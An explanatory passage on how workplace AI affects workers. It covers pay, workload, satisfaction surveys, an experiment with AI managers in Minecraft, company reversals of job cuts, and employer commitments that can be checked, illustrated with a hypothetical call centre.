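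Schulz and colleagues' finding about workers' say over pay is more relevant to people-first principles. Where employers consulted or negotiated with staff about pay, the lowest-qualified AI users earned considerably more, and pay among AI users was more equal. But frequent AI use combined with more involvement was associated with lower pay overall, so having a say may have changed how pay was distributed without increasing the total. Only about a third of employers consulted or negotiated over pay. The survey counted consultation and negotiation together, so it can't show whether consulting staff is enough or employers have to negotiate.

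### The work that remains

An agent's job can get harder even if pay and hours stay the same. Suppose an agent answers 30 simple enquiries of 4 minutes each and 30 difficult ones of 10 minutes each every day, which takes 7 hours. The company then has the drafting program handle all the simple ones. If it keeps the target of 60 enquiries a day, the agent now needs 10 hours. If it lowers the target to 42, the work takes 7 hours again, but the agent answers 42 difficult enquiries a day instead of 30, with no simple ones in between.

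The Danish records could not show this change because they cover hours worked, not tasks. The survey does show that AI creates work as well as saving it. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that actively supported the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. According to RFBerlin, roughly a third of the new tasks involved reviewing AI's output or checking that it complied with rules. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks. For example, some teachers now have to spot homework written by AI.

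New tasks can make a job more interesting, and these figures don't show that most workers were overloaded. But the Institute for the Future of Work's review linked new workplace technologies to more intense work. An employer that measures only time saved will miss any added effort, so the call centre would also have to look at the mix of enquiries, the breaks between them and the time agents spend correcting drafts.

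Under the scoring program, an agent who takes over the hardest work could also move closer to a warning.

### Why satisfaction can hold up while terms get worse

Employers often use staff surveys to check whether AI has helped, and the results can be reassuring. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) used nationally representative data from Finland for 2018 to 2023 and found no systematic link between how much people used AI and their job satisfaction. People who worked with AI themselves were more engaged in their work, especially if AI was essential to their job. Fear of replacement by technology stayed stable and did not predict who later changed jobs or left work.

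Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's high-trust institutions and strong safety net may soften the effects of new technology. If so, the results may not apply in a country where losing a job also means losing health insurance. Most of the data also come from before generative AI was common.

An experiment shows how workers can remain content on much lower pay. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The workers had already rated their own skill on the same scale.

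The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. One AI system followed rules that people had written about how quickly a worker should progress. Another had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness, compared with a human manager | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | | |
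| Human with advice from the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI trained on ratings of videos | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40% less than those under a human manager, yet they felt no less fairly treated and were just as motivated. When a human manager rated workers lower than they rated themselves, they felt unfairly treated, but the same gap mattered less when the rating came from the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think people see less disrespect in an impersonal judgement, and they warn of "silent exploitation".

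That may be too strong a description of what happened. No objective standard established what each worker deserved, and the human managers were generous, rating 46% of performances as advanced when only 31% of workers put themselves in that category. The workers also couldn't talk to one another, so those earning 18 cents couldn't know that others were earning 29. In a real call centre they would probably find out. Pay that was 60% lower did reduce motivation. The participants were mostly young men playing a game for about 40 minutes, so the results may not apply to people who live on a wage for years.

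Still, the experiment shows why an employer can't use motivation as evidence of fair pay. People judge their terms partly by their expectations and by what they know of other people's terms, and software can change their pay without changing either. Reported satisfaction can also stay steady when a job becomes both more interesting and more tiring, because the two effects roughly cancel out in a worker's answer to a single question.

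Another weakness of survey averages is that they exclude people who have left. Suppose 200 of the call centre's agents rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10 and the other 100 rate it at 5, for an average of 6.3. The company then cuts the less satisfied 100, and the remaining agents' workload rises until they rate their satisfaction at 6.4. The average has gone up, even though 100 people have lost their jobs and the rest are less satisfied.

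### Companies that cut jobs and restored them

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal of 45 call-centre job cuts and Klarna's return to human customer service show that companies can overestimate their software and change course when this becomes clear. They are weaker evidence that either company put its workers first. A worker whose job is saved may still have spent weeks expecting to lose it. When a company starts hiring again, its former staff benefit only if it rehires them on terms at least as good as before. Software has also improved since these reversals, so a company that restored jobs because its chatbot was inadequate could cut them again once it buys a better one.

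It was easier to hold the bank to its plan because the plan concerned a specific number of jobs. Klarna's statement was about how much work its chatbot did, and did not commit the company to employing anyone.

Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and 中财网 reports that it will use automation to do so. If 7% of those workers left each year for four years and the company replaced none of them, the workforce would shrink by about 25% without any dismissals, but newcomers would have that many fewer jobs open to them. Employees could reasonably ask the company now how much of the cut it expects to make this way.

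### What an employer can honestly promise

Employers can fairly say that they cannot guarantee jobs that competition will remove. A call centre that promised to keep all 300 agents permanently might lose its contract to a cheaper rival and have to dismiss them all. An employer that gives an unlimited guarantee is therefore either taking a serious risk or making a promise it expects to break.

But this is only an argument against guaranteeing jobs. An employer can still decide how it makes cuts and what it does with the savings. Suppose the call centre gives the 100 agents six months' paid notice after the program has taken over their work (£1.5 million), spends £3,000 on retraining each of them (£300,000) and shares a tenth of the annual savings with its staff (£300,000). This would cost £2.1 million in the first year, when the cuts save £3 million, and £300,000 in each later year. The notice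 would cost much less if the company announced the cuts while it still needed the agents' work.

A rival that offered its agents nothing could still undercut the company, and if the rival passed on all its savings to customers, the company might have little left to share. But many employers will keep at least part of their savings, and they can't blame competition if they don't share them with workers.

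Such promises are worth more when someone outside management can check them. The figures in the table are examples of what the call centre might promise.

| Subject | Wording that nobody can check | Wording that someone can check | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We will be open about change" | No job ends within six months of written notice, whatever the reason for the cut | Dates of letters and dismissals |
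| Redeployment | "We will redeploy where possible" | Every displaced agent gets an offer of any suitable vacancy at the same pay before outsiders can apply | Vacancies, offers and payslips |
| Retraining | "We invest in our people" | Each displaced agent gets 80 paid hours of training, and the company publishes how many have jobs six months later | Timesheets and a follow-up survey |
| New workers | "AI will create opportunities" | The company hires at least 20 trainees a year until 2029 | Payroll |
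| Pay and hours | "Everyone will share the benefits" | Each agent gets £500 a year, or a shift ten minutes shorter at the same pay, while the program is in use | Payslips and rotas |
| Workload | "AI will free people for better work" | Daily targets fall when the share of difficult enquiries rises | Enquiries by type, length and agent |

Promises of notice, redeployment, hiring and fixed payments are the easiest to check because payroll and dated letters record them. A promised percentage of savings is harder to check because management calculates the savings and can deduct new costs from them. A fixed payment may be smaller, but workers can see whether it has arrived. Attendance records are not enough to check a promise of retraining, because a company can run a course that doesn't improve anyone's job prospects.

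A commitment that applies only to "cuts caused by AI" also leaves room for dispute about the cause, so the notice in the table covers every cut. If an employer attributes a cut to AI, it should say which work the software now does. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports similar advice from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data company Lightcast, who say a plan must name the work AI changes. At the call centre, a claim that the drafting program has taken over billing enquiries would be easy to test. If agents are still answering them six months later, either the program has failed or the company had another reason for the cuts.
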